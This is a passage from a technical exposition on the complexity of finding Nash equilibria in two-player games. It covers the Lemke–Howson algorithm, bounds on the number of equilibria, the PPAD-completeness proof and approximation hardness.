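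If the payoffs are rational, some equilibrium has rational probabilities. For the right guess of supports, the linear program has a solution at a vertex of its feasible region, and that vertex is the solution of a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. Cramer's rule shows that the number of digits in this solution is polynomial in the size of the game. This bound matters for membership in NP, because an equilibrium that took exponentially long to write down could not be checked quickly.

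An m×n game has (2ᵐ − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) pairs of supports. We can rule out many of these if the game is nondegenerate, which means that no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than strategies in its support. Almost all games are nondegenerate. In any equilibrium, each player's support contains only best responses to the other's strategy, so in a nondegenerate game the two supports must be the same size. For n×n games, this leaves C(2n, n) − 1 pairs, which is 5 for n = 2, 184,755 for n = 10 and about 138 billion for n = 20.

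The search is fast if some equilibrium has small supports, because there are at most about n²ᵏ pairs of supports with up to k strategies each, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k. It is also fast if one player has few strategies. In a nondegenerate game with d rows and n columns, if the column player uses k columns, the row player leaves d − k rows unused. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* that each guess is therefore a choice of d items, the used columns and the unused rows, from the d + n rows and columns. For 4 rows and 100 columns, there are about 4.6 million guesses.

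### Equilibrium as a complementarity problem

We can also write the equilibrium conditions without mentioning supports. Add a constant to each player's payoffs to make them positive, then divide y by u and x by v, as in the short form of the linear program for zero-sum games. The conditions become

- x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, Ay ≤ 1 and Bᵀx ≤ 1
- for every row i, x_i = 0 or (Ay)_i = 1
- for every column j, y_j = 0 or (Bᵀx)_j = 1

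In other words, every pure strategy is either unused or a best response. If we stack x and y into one vector z and let C = [[0, A], [Bᵀ, 0]], the problem is to find a nonzero z with

z ≥ 0, w = 1 − Cz ≥ 0 and zᵀw = 0.

Since z and w have no negative entries, zᵀw = 0 means that, for every i, z_i or w_i is zero. This is a linear complementarity problem, in which everything is linear except these either/or conditions. Rescaling x and y so that each sums to 1 gives an equilibrium. The solution z = 0, which game theorists call the artificial equilibrium, does not correspond to any pair of strategies but is a useful starting point.

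The inequalities confine x to a polytope P and y to a polytope Q. We number all the rows and columns and use the numbers as labels to keep track of the either/or conditions. A point x has the label of every row it doesn't use and every column that is a best response to it. A point y has the label of every column it doesn't use and every row that is a best response to it. An equilibrium is a pair (x, y), other than (0, 0), in which every label belongs to x, y or both.

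In the running example, A = [[3, 1], [1, 2]] and B = [[1, 2], [3, 1]]. Let top, bottom, left and right have labels 1, 2, 3 and 4. The vertices of the two polytopes are:

| Vertex x of P | Labels of x | Vertex y of Q | Labels of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 2 | (0, 0) | 3, 4 |
| (1/2, 0) | 2, 4 | (1/3, 0) | 1, 4 |
| (0, 1/3) | 1, 3 | (0, 1/2) | 2, 3 |
| (2/5, 1/5) | 3, 4 | (1/5, 2/5) | 1, 2 |

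The only pairs with all four labels are the artificial equilibrium and the pair in the last row, which rescales to the equilibrium x = (2/3, 1/3), y = (1/3, 2/3).

Listing vertices this way is faster than listing supports, because the inequalities exclude supports whose strategies have equal but not maximal payoffs. For n×n games, von Stengel compares about 2.6ⁿ vertices with about 4ⁿ pairs of supports. For a game with 4 rows and 100 columns, P has at most 5,252 vertices.

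### Following a path

In 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm that finds one equilibrium without listing all the vertices. It starts at the artificial equilibrium and gives up one label of our choice, after which every step is forced. In the running example, suppose we give up label 1 by increasing x₁ from zero.

1. x moves along an edge of P from (0, 0) to (1/2, 0), where right becomes a best response. This adds label 4, which y already has because it doesn't use right.
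2. Since y no longer needs label 4, it moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1/2). Bottom becomes a best response, which adds label 2. Now label 2 is the duplicate.
3. x gives up label 2 and moves to (2/5, 1/5), where left becomes a best response as well as right. This adds label 3.
4. y gives up label 3 and moves to (1/5, 2/5), where top becomes a best response as well as bottom. This adds label 1, so the pair has all its labels again.

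The first two steps resemble a sequence of best replies. The row player chooses top, the column player answers with right, and the row player's best reply to right is bottom. If the row player then switched completely to bottom, the endless cycle we saw earlier would start. The algorithm instead moves probability from top to bottom only until left is as good as right for the column player.

Each step is a pivot, as in the simplex method for linear programs. One variable increases from zero until another constraint becomes an equality. The duplicate label determines which variable may increase, whereas the simplex method uses the objective function for this. A pivot takes polynomial time, so the running time depends mainly on the number of pivots.

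### Why the path must end at an equilibrium

Let k be the label that we give up, and consider all pairs of vertices that have every other label. We can leave a pair that also has label k in exactly one way, by giving up k. A pair that lacks k has exactly one duplicate label, which we can give up in either polytope, so we can leave it in two ways. The pairs therefore form separate paths and cycles, and the ends of the paths are exactly the pairs that have all the labels.

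The algorithm starts at one end of a path. It can't return to a pair it has already visited, since that pair would then need an extra edge. There are finitely many pairs, so it must reach another end, which is an equilibrium. This proves, without using Brouwer's theorem, that every nondegenerate game has an equilibrium. A symbolic perturbation of the constraints extends the argument to degenerate games. The class PPAD generalises this argument to other directed paths.

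Every path has two ends, so the number of ends is even. One of them is the artificial equilibrium, and the rest are equilibria of the game. A nondegenerate game therefore has an odd number of equilibria.

The 3×2 game above has three equilibria. If we give up the label of the second row, the path from the artificial equilibrium leads to x = (0, 3/5, 2/5), y = (1/3, 2/3). Another path for the same label joins the pure equilibrium in the first row and first column to the third equilibrium, x = (2/3, 1/3, 0), y = (2/3, 1/3). If we give up the label of the first row instead, we reach the pure equilibrium from the artificial one in two steps. We can reach any pure equilibrium in two steps by giving up the label of its row or its column.

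Running the Lemke–Howson algorithm with every label, and restarting it from each equilibrium found, can still miss some equilibria. Von Stengel describes a 3×3 example by Robert Wilson in which every path from the start leads to the same equilibrium, while the other two equilibria are connected only to each other. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) shows that the algorithm can miss equilibria even when A + B has rank one.

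Lloyd Shapley showed in 1974 that the paths also have a direction. Every pair with all its labels has an index of +1 or −1, determined by the sign of a determinant whose columns are the normal vectors of the constraints that hold with equality. A pivot replaces one column and reverses the sign. Swapping the two columns with the duplicate label before the next pivot restores the sign. The two ends of a path therefore have opposite indices. The artificial equilibrium has index −1 by convention, so Lemke–Howson always finds an equilibrium of index +1 when it starts there. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) places the problem of finding any equilibrium with this index in PPADS, a class that contains PPAD. A solution to a PPADS problem must be the end of a directed path, not the start of another one.

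### How many equilibria a game can have

In a game where both players earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, they are in equilibrium when both mix evenly over the same nonempty set of actions. With n actions, this gives 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. Quint and Shubik conjectured in 1997 that no nondegenerate n×n game has more. The conjecture is true for n up to 4, and *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) proves it for n = 5, where the maximum is 31. Von Stengel disproved it for n = 6 in 1999 with a game that has 75 equilibria, 12 more than the conjecture allows. The same construction gives about 2.4ⁿ/√n equilibria for larger n, while the number of vertices limits the total to about 2.6ⁿ/√n.

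The proof for n = 5 uses the index. If an edge of P joins two equilibrium strategies, their equilibria have opposite indices. The equilibrium strategies of index +1 therefore form a set of vertices with no edges between them, as do those of index −1. A computer can quickly calculate how large two such sets can be.

Ickstadt and colleagues applied similar methods to games that are not square. A nondegenerate 3×n game can have 2n + 1 equilibria if n is 3 or at least 5, which uses every vertex of P except 0. The maximum for 4×5 games is 17, although P can have up to 26 vertices besides 0. They proved this by checking, by computer, all 9! ways of matching the labels for each of 39 × 68 pairs of polytopes. They also constructed games with a fixed number of rows and a growing number of columns in which almost all vertices of P belong to equilibria. Any algorithm that lists all the equilibria of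 these games must therefore list about as many equilibria as P has vertices.

The 2ⁿ − 1 limit can fail even in symmetric games. Von Stengel (2012) shows this in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* with the game (C, Cᵀ), where C is the block matrix from the complementarity problem. Each equilibrium of this game pairs two solutions of the original problem, chosen independently except that they cannot both be the artificial equilibrium. The 6×6 game with 75 equilibria thus produces a symmetric 12×12 game with 76² − 1 = 5,775 equilibria, more than 2¹² − 1 = 4,095. However, Quint and Shubik proved that the limit holds when the players always receive the same payoff.

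A large number of equilibria doesn't make it hard to find one. In the matching game above, the players are in equilibrium whenever they both choose the same action.

### One polytope for symmetric games

For a symmetric game (C, Cᵀ) with positive payoffs, P and Q are the same polytope,

S = {z ≥ 0, Cz ≤ 1}.

We can find a symmetric equilibrium by following a path in a single copy of S. *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) describes this version of Lemke–Howson. Strategy i now has one label for both players, and z has label i if z_i = 0 or (Cz)_i = 1. A nonzero vertex with all n labels gives a symmetric equilibrium when we rescale z to sum to 1. As before, we start at 0, give up one label, and keep dropping the duplicate label.

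Adding 11 to the payoffs of chicken gives C = [[11, 10], [12, 1]]. If we drop the label for swerving, z₁ increases to 1/12, where driving straight becomes a best response. Its label is now a duplicate because z₂ is also zero. We then increase z₂ and reach z = (9/109, 1/109), where both actions are best responses. Rescaling gives (0.9, 0.1), the symmetric equilibrium. The ordinary algorithm, if it first drops the row player's label for swerving, also takes two steps but finds the equilibrium in which the row player swerves and the column player drives straight.

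The symmetric version has n variables instead of 2n, so each pivot takes less computation, but its paths need not be shorter. For any bimatrix game (A, B), the ordinary algorithm takes the same steps as the symmetric algorithm applied to the block matrix C. So if a d×d game has a long path, some symmetric game with 2d strategies has a path of the same length.

Requiring a symmetric equilibrium can make the path much longer. In 1994 Walter Morris constructed d-dimensional polytopes on which such paths are exponentially long for every starting label. Savani and von Stengel interpret these polytopes as symmetric games, on which the symmetric algorithm needs about 1.25ᵈ steps to reach the only symmetric equilibrium, even with the best starting label. On the same games, the ordinary algorithm finds a pure asymmetric equilibrium in two or three steps.

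We can make the ordinary algorithm slow as well by replacing the column player's payoffs with the identity matrix. McLennan and Tourky showed in *Imitation Games and Computation* that every other step of the ordinary algorithm on the resulting imitation game is a step of the symmetric algorithm on the original game, so Morris's long paths become long Lemke–Howson paths.

### Exponentially long paths

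Savani and von Stengel had already found another family of games with long paths, with one d×d game for every even d. Each game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use all their strategies. The number of steps is proportional to about 2.06ᵈ for the worst starting label and about 1.43ᵈ for the best. In the 6×6 game, the longest path has 88 steps and the shortest has 16. For the 20×20 game, their formulas give 2,178,308 and 3,192 steps.

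The construction uses dual cyclic polytopes, which have as many vertices as possible for their dimension and number of facets. We can write each vertex as a string of d ones and d zeros, in which every block of ones between two zeros has even length. A pivot moves a one from one end of an even block to the other. The strings for d − 2 fit inside the strings for d, so the longest path for d contains copies of paths for d − 2. Its length (4, 20, 88, ...) is always one less than a Fibonacci number. The 6×6 game with 75 equilibria comes from the same polytopes. Savani and von Stengel give a version of the hard 6×6 game that has 75 equilibria when we reorder the rows of A without changing B.

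However, a program that tries the full supports first immediately finds the equilibrium of any of these d×d games. Savani and von Stengel therefore extended the construction to d×2d games, where the row player uses all d rows in every equilibrium but the column player uses only d of the 2d columns. If we shuffle the columns at random, a search over supports needs about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ guesses on average, and the Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long. But someone who knows the construction, though not the shuffle, can find an equilibrium in 2d + 1 specially chosen pivots. Savani and von Stengel's *Unit Vector Games* (2015) gives a simpler construction that is also hard for both methods.

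Games like these are unlikely to arise in practice. Ickstadt and colleagues warn that the payoffs must be very precise, with a number of digits that seems to grow in proportion to d, and that too much rounding destroys the long paths. In *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008) measured running times that grew only polynomially on uniformly random games.

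### No shortcut to the same equilibrium

A long path does not rule out a faster way to find the equilibrium at its end. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding any of the equilibria that Lemke–Howson could return, for any starting label, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE, which contains NP, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Following a Lemke–Howson path needs little memory because the algorithm stores only its current position.

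The proof starts from a directed graph with 2ⁿ vertices, in which two small circuits compute the next and previous vertex. The task is to find the far end of the path that starts at the vertex 00…0. This problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a quick way to check that a proposed end belongs to that path. Finding any end other than 00…0 is the standard PPAD-complete problem, and a proposed answer is easy to check.

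Goldberg and colleagues turn this into a question about Lemke–Howson by using another description of the algorithm. Dropping a label is like adding a large bonus to a player's payoff for using one strategy. At first, the only equilibrium consists of that strategy and the best reply to it. The algorithm then follows the equilibrium continuously as the bonus changes, until it reaches zero. Goldberg and colleagues construct a game in which this process follows the path in the graph. Since the starting label could interfere with the construction, they put two copies of the construction into a larger game. At least one copy does not contain the strategy with the bonus, and the final probabilities in that copy identify the far end of the path.

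They prove a similar result for the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, a method meant to predict which equilibrium players will choose when a game has several. The procedure gradually changes a simple game into the real one and follows the equilibrium as it moves. Finding the equilibrium it selects is PSPACE-complete even with two players.

An algorithm that may return any equilibrium does not have to solve these problems. Finding an arbitrary equilibrium is in NP, so it cannot be PSPACE-complete unless NP = PSPACE.

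## The proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete

The Lemke–Howson algorithm always finds an equilibrium because a path with one known end must have another. Christos Papadimitriou based the definition of PPAD, which stands for "polynomial parity argument, directed version", on this argument. The easier half of the proof that equilibrium search is PPAD-complete turns a game into a path, which Lemke–Howson almost does already. The harder half takes any path that a pair of circuits can describe and builds a two-player game in which any equilibrium can be used to find an end of a path.

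### End of the Line

The standard PPAD problem is called End of the Line. Its input is a pair of Boolean circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor, which each turn a string of n bits into another string of n bits. The 2ⁿ strings are the vertices of a directed graph, with an edge from x to y exactly when S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Since both circuits have to agree on an edge, no vertex has more than one edge in or one edge out, and the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. The circuits must also satisfy P(00…0) = 00…0 ≠ S(00…0), so that no edge leads into 00…0. The task is to find a string x with

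P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 00…0.

The first condition means that no edge leaves x. The second means that no edge enters x and that x is not the known start. This is the definition in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, the full 2009 paper by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, whose survey has the same title. PPAD consists of all search problems that reduce to End of the Line.

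For n = 3, suppose the edges are 000 → 101 → 011 and 110 → 010, and both circuits map the other three strings to themselves. Such a string counts as a cycle of length one, so it is not a solution. The solutions are 011, 110 and 010, and an algorithm may return any of them.

The circuits can be small even when the path is very long. A circuit that adds 1 to an n-bit number needs only a few gates per bit, but the path it produces from 00…0 visits all 2ⁿ strings. For n = 100, a computer that followed a billion edges per second would take about 40 trillion years to reach the end. We can see from this circuit that the path ends at 11…1, but other circuits can produce paths with no obvious pattern. A polynomial-time algorithm would need a shortcut that works for every pair of circuits.

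### Why equilibrium search belongs to PPAD

Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that the two-player problem is in PPAD. One proof uses the Lemke–Howson paths for one fixed label. Each pair of polytope vertices on these paths is encoded as a string of bits that lists the constraints holding with equality. A single pivot computes a neighbouring pair, and Shapley's signs determine which neighbour is next and which is previous, so small circuits can compute both neighbours. The artificial equilibrium is encoded as 00…0, and the circuits map any string that does not encode a pair on these paths to itself. Every other end of a path is an equilibrium.

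Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives another route, which works for any number of players if an approximate equilibrium is good enough. The survey version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* explains it for a continuous function F from a square to itself. It divides the square into tiny triangles and colours each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which F moves it. If the corners of a triangle have three different colours, F moves three neighbouring points in conflicting directions. F cannot change much over such a short distance, so it barely moves any of them, and each is an approximate fixed point.

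To find such a triangle, we walk from triangle to triangle, crossing only edges with one red and one yellow end. The colouring rules allow such edges on only one side of the square, and we can arrange for that side to have exactly one, where we enter. If a triangle's third corner is red or yellow, the triangle has exactly two red-yellow edges, so we enter by one and leave by the other. If the third corner is blue, the triangle has no other red-yellow edge and the walk stops. We can't walk in a circle or leave the square, so we eventually reach a triangle with all three colours. The same method finds an approximate equilibrium when we apply it to Nash's rule for adjusting strategies.

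### From paths to fixed points

The hardness proof goes in the opposite direction and begins by turning End of the Line into a fixed-point problem. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou divide the unit cube into tiny cubes, with 2ⁿ⁺⁴ along each side, and give each tiny cube one of four colours. The colour determines how a function moves the centre of the tiny cube:

| Colour | Movement |
|---|---|
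| 0 | (−α, −α, −α) |
| 1 | (α, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, α, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, α) |

Here α is much smaller than the side of a tiny cube. A circuit computes each tiny cube's colour from its coordinates, and the colours on the surface of the unit cube make the function point inwards. The task is to find a point where tiny cubes of all four colours meet.

These are the only places where the movements can cancel. Suppose there are k tiny cubes, of which k₀, k₁, k₂ and k₃ have colours 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their movements add up to α(k₁ − k₀, k₂ − k₀, k₃ − k₀), which is zero only if all four numbers are equal. All four colours must also be present if every coordinate of the sum is smaller than αk/5 in absolute value. If colour 0 were missing, some coordinate would be at least αk/3, which is too large. If colour 1 were missing, k₀ would be less than k/5, so k₂ and k₃ would each be less than 2k/5, and the numbers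 could not add up to k. The same argument applies to colours 2 and 3.

The next step is to draw the graph inside the cube. Each vertex u, read as a binary number, gets a short segment near one of the cube's bottom edges and another near one of its top edges, and a line joins the two. If the graph has an edge from u to v, another line runs from the top segment of u to the bottom segment of v. It descends at the horizontal position (8v + 2, 8u + 10), measured in tiny cubes. No other graph edge has the same u and v, so the lines never meet.

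The tiny cubes inside the unit cube have colour 0, except the few that touch a line. Four cubes with colours 1, 2, 3 and 3 surround each piece of a line, forming a tube that keeps colour 0 away from the centre. Colour 0 can therefore meet all three other colours only where a tube stops, at an end of a path. The end at 00…0 is an exception because its tube starts in a corner of the unit cube, where the colours on the surface seal it.

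The colouring circuit uses the coordinates of a tiny cube to calculate which u and v a line at that position would belong to. It then runs S and P to check whether the graph contains the edge between u and v, so it never has to follow a path.

### From fixed points to a circuit with a loop

We can write the fixed-point condition as a circuit whose output feeds back into its input. Three numbers x, y and z between 0 and 1 represent a point in the cube. Some gates extract the first binary digits of each number, which identify the tiny cube that contains the point. Logic gates then compute that cube's colour, arithmetic gates add the corresponding movement to the point, and copy gates set x, y and z equal to the result. The circuit tolerates a small error in each gate and needs only nine kinds of gate: set a constant, multiply by a constant, copy, add, subtract, compare, AND, OR and NOT.

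The comparison gate in the proof may output anything when its inputs are equal, because no game can implement an exact comparison. Suppose a gate outputs 1 if x is less than 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and we feed its output back in as x. No value of x is consistent, since x would have to be 1 if it is less than 1/2 and 0 if it is at least 1/2. But the proof turns every such circuit into a game, and every game has an equilibrium, which would give a consistent value of x. Allowing any output when the inputs are equal makes x = 1/2 consistent.

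As a result, the circuit can read the wrong digits for a point on the boundary between two tiny cubes. To correct for this, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou repeat the calculation at many nearby points and average the movements. They shift each coordinate by −20α, −19α, and so on up to 20α, which gives 41³ = 68,921 points. In each coordinate, at most one of the 41 shifts lands too close to a boundary, so at most 3 × 41² = 5,043 points give bad results.

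If the average movement is zero, the movements at the good points must cancel those at the bad points, so the movements at the good points sum to at most 5,043α in each coordinate. There are at least 63,878 good points, and a fifth of that is more than 12,775, so by the counting argument above, all four colours occur among the good points. Since all the points are very close together, a place where the four colours meet must be nearby. The margin is large enough to absorb the small errors in the gates.

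### Gates made of players

The next step replaces each number in the circuit with a player who has two strategies, 0 and 1. The number is the probability that the player chooses 1. Additional players connect these probabilities so that they behave like the inputs and outputs of gates.

In an addition gate, players v₁ and v₂ represent the inputs by choosing 1 with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and v₃ represents the output by choosing 1 with probability p₃. A mediator w bets on either the inputs or the output. If w bets on the inputs, it gets a payoff of 1 for each input player who chooses 1, which averages p₁ + p₂. If w bets on the output, it gets 1 when v₃ chooses 1, which averages p₃. Player v₃ gets 1 for choosing 1 when w bets on the inputs, or for choosing 0 when w bets on the output.

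If p₃ were greater than p₁ + p₂, w would bet on the output. Player v₃ would then always choose 0, so p₃ would be 0, which is a contradiction. If p₃ were less than both p₁ + p₂ and 1, w would bet on the inputs, and v₃ would always choose 1, which is also a contradiction. So in every equilibrium,

p₃ = min(p₁ + p₂, 1).

With inputs of 0.3 and 0.4, v₃ chooses 1 with probability 0.7. v₃ is willing to mix only if w bets on each side with probability 1/2.

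The gate does not affect the payoffs of v₁ and v₂, so both players can be the outputs of other gates. Removing v₂ turns the addition gate into a copy gate. If w also earns ζ instead of 1 when v₁ chooses 1, the gate multiplies by the constant ζ. If the players only approximately maximise their payoffs, the output is off by at most the amount by which a strategy they use may fall short of the best one.

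### From many players to two

The resulting game has many players, but each player's payoff depends on only a few others. In the next step, which the survey compares to hiring lawyers, a few lawyers play the game on behalf of all the original players. Each lawyer chooses a client and one of the client's two strategies. To prevent conflicts of interest, no lawyer represents two clients who affect each other's payoffs or who both affect a third client's payoff.

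In 2005 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou used this idea to prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon reduced the number to three, as did Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, independently and with a different proof. Two players did not seem to be enough for the construction to avoid conflicts of interest. Two-player games also seemed like they might be easier for other reasons. For example, a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Early papers on the three- and four-player results even included the conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium of any two-player game.

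*Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium* (Chen and Deng, 2005) disproved this expectation, assuming PPAD ≠ P. Chen and Deng released the proof a few weeks after the four-player result and published it at a conference in 2006. In the proof, the row player represents all the players who hold numbers, and the column player represents all the mediators. A player who represents K clients has 2K strategies.

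The two players, acting as lawyers, must each give all their clients about the same probability, because a client with too little could not represent the full range of numbers. Chen and Deng achieve this with a large version of Matching Pennies. They pair each of the row player's clients with one of the column player's. If the players choose paired clients, the row player wins a very large amount M from the column player. Otherwise, both payoffs are zero. The gates then add between 0 and 1 to each payoff.

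Suppose that in an equilibrium the row player chooses client v with a probability more than 1/M higher than that of another client u. The column player then loses so much more by choosing v's partner than by choosing u's partner that the payoffs from the gates cannot make up the difference, so the column player never chooses v's partner. The row player then has no chance of winning M with v and would do better with some other client, so the row player never chooses v, which is a contradiction. The row player's probabilities for the K clients therefore differ by at most 1/M. The column player's probabilities do too. If one client's probability were over 1/M lower than another's, the row player would never choose the first client's partner, which is impossible because the row player's probabilities are nearly equal. With K = 4 and M = 1,000, both players must therefore choose each client with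 a probability between 0.249 and 0.251.

The gates work almost as before. The probability that the row player chooses client v₃ and strategy 1 now represents p₃, which can range from 0 to about 1/K instead of from 0 to 1. When the column player chooses between mediator w's two strategies, the large stakes don't matter because they are the same for both. The difference between the two payoffs is again p₁ + p₂ − p₃, so by the same argument, p₃ must equal p₁ + p₂ unless p₃ reaches its upper limit.

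This works for addition because an average payoff is a sum over the opponent's possible choices. It would not work for a gate that multiplied two variables, because the mediator's payoff would have to depend on two clients' choices at once, and the row player chooses only one client at a time. The circuit has no such gates, since it multiplies only by constants.

Multiplying the probabilities for x, y and z in an equilibrium of the two-player game by K gives a point in the cube. All four colours meet near this point, and its location identifies an end of a path in the original graph. The number of strategies and the number of digits in the payoffs are polynomial in the size of the original circuits, so this is a valid reduction. Together with Papadimitriou's 1994 result, it shows that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Nash used fixed points to prove that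 equilibria exist, and the reduction shows conversely that any fast method for finding equilibria would also give a fast method for finding approximate fixed points.

### Less precise equilibria

Because M is exponentially large, the reduction tolerates only exponentially small errors once we rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. It therefore left open whether an equilibrium with a regret of, for example, 1/n is easy to find. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proved that, for every positive constant c, finding an n⁻ᶜ-approximate equilibrium of an n×n game is PPAD-complete.

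The main change is to the shape of the grid. A three-dimensional cube can hold exponentially many cells only if they are exponentially small, but in a high-dimensional cube they can be much larger. A 100-dimensional grid with 8 cells along each side has 8¹⁰⁰ = 2³⁰⁰ cells, as many as a three-dimensional grid with 2¹⁰⁰ cells along each side. Chen and colleagues showed how to draw any End of the Line graph inside a high-dimensional grid with a fixed number of cells along each side. The numbers in the circuit then need much less precision. But averaging over 41 shifts in each of d coordinates would require 41ᵈ points, so Chen and colleagues also proved a new geometric lemma that avoids using exponentially many.

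Their theorem implies that no fully polynomial approximation scheme exists unless PPAD = P, which is unlikely. Such a scheme would find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, so with ε = 1/n it would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time. The theorem does not rule out algorithms that run in polynomial time for any fixed ε but slow down more sharply as ε shrinks, with a running time such as n^(1/ε).

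The hardness proofs use a stricter notion of approximation than regret, in which every strategy a player uses must earn almost as much as the best one. An ε-approximate equilibrium, by contrast, can give a small probability to a very bad strategy. This difference does not affect the result, because we can remove such strategies. For two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* gives a polynomial-time method that turns any ε-approximate equilibrium into one in which every strategy in use is within √ε(√ε + 5) of the best.

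### Pure-Circuit

To prove that another problem is PPAD-hard, researchers can start from the circuit instead of repeating the whole proof. The older version has nine kinds of gate, and the proof must simulate all of them accurately in the new problem. *PURE-CIRCUIT* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much simpler starting point, in which each value is 0, 1 or "garbage".

The circuits can contain loops, so there may be no values consistent with ordinary logic gates alone. For example, if three NOT gates form a loop, a 0 becomes a 1 after going round once. Allowing garbage as a value solves this problem, but if a NOT gate may output anything when its input is garbage, we can trivially satisfy every gate by setting every value to garbage.

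The solution is a gate called PURIFY, which has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs are copies of it. If the input is garbage, at least one output must be 0 or 1, but it can be either output and either value. At most one output of each gate is therefore garbage, so a tree of PURIFY gates with a garbage input has at most one garbage value among its final outputs. The tree serves the same purpose as averaging over 68,921 points in the original proof, where most of the points are good even if the starting point is on a boundary.

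A logic gate must also output the correct bit whenever its valid inputs are enough to determine it. For example, an AND gate must output 0 if one of its inputs is 0, even if the other is garbage. With this rule and PURIFY, Deligkas and colleagues proved that Pure-Circuit is PPAD-complete. They also showed that weakening any of the requirements on the gates makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

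Because these requirements are so loose, the reductions lose little accuracy. In a polymatrix game, each of many players plays a two-player game with each neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs. Suppose each player has two strategies and may use only those whose payoff is within ε of the best. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/3, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/3. Earlier work had shown hardness only for some unknown, extremely small constant ε.

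### Evidence that PPAD is not in P

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, because every PPAD problem is also in NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity. There is also no sign of a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists AI-generated solutions to open problems in theoretical computer science and related fields, includes a new theorem about PPAD but no such algorithm.

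If an algorithm can run the circuits S and P but not look inside them, End of the Line provably takes exponential time. The proof uses an adversary who makes up the graph as the algorithm explores it. When the algorithm asks about the last known vertex of the path, the adversary extends the path to an unused string. When it asks about an unused string, the adversary says that both circuits map that string to itself. Each question uses up only one string, so a deterministic algorithm can't be sure it has found an end until it has asked about 2ⁿ questions. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved a similar exponential bound for fixed points in 1989, and Chen and colleagues report that others have extended it to randomised and quantum algorithms.

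A real algorithm, however, can look inside the circuits. Complexity theorists express results like the one above using oracles, which are imaginary subroutines that an algorithm can call but not inspect. There are oracles for which PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm, but a statement that is true with an oracle can be false without one. For example, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes an oracle for which some problems that quantum computers can solve quickly have no interactive proofs, although all such problems have interactive proofs without an oracle.

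Cryptography provides better evidence, because it gives circuits that should be hard to analyse even for an algorithm that can inspect them. Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen showed in 2015 that End of the Line is hard if one-way functions and a powerful form of program obfuscation exist and both are highly secure. In their construction, each vertex on the path contains a step number and a signature. The successor circuit checks the signature and produces the next one, while obfuscation hides the signing key. To find the end without following the whole path, an algorithm would have to forge the last signature. A further technique makes the steps reversible, so there is also a predecessor circuit.

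Later researchers replaced obfuscation with more familiar assumptions. One concerns learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers depend on its difficulty. In 2021 Ruta Jawale, Yael Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang proved that PPAD is hard, and so not equal to P, if solving this problem takes time at least 2^(n^δ) for some positive δ.

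The evidence for P ≠ NP is still stronger than the evidence for PPAD ≠ P. PPAD ≠ P implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP could be true even if PPAD = P. Tens of thousands of problems from many fields are known to be NP-complete, while the known PPAD-complete problems are fewer and mostly concern fixed points and equilibria. The algebraic version of P ≠ NP is now a theorem. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof, released by Anthropic in November 2026, that algebraic circuits for the permanent of a matrix must be larger than any polynomial. The survey by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou accepts that we should be a little less confident that PPAD is hard than that NP is, but argues that it is hard to imagine an algorithm that skips to the end of every exponentially long path.

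A sceptic could reply that linear programming once looked similar. The simplex method can also follow exponentially long paths, but in 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that another method finds the optimum in polynomial time without following them. Long-standing assumptions can also be wrong. Since 1999, researchers had derived many lower bounds from the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that the NP-complete problem 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some positive c, where n is the number of variables. Few lower bounds had seemed safer. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), apart from a polynomial factor. The algorithm is only slightly faster than the hypothesis allows, and far too slow to threaten P ≠ NP or the assumption about learning with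 errors.

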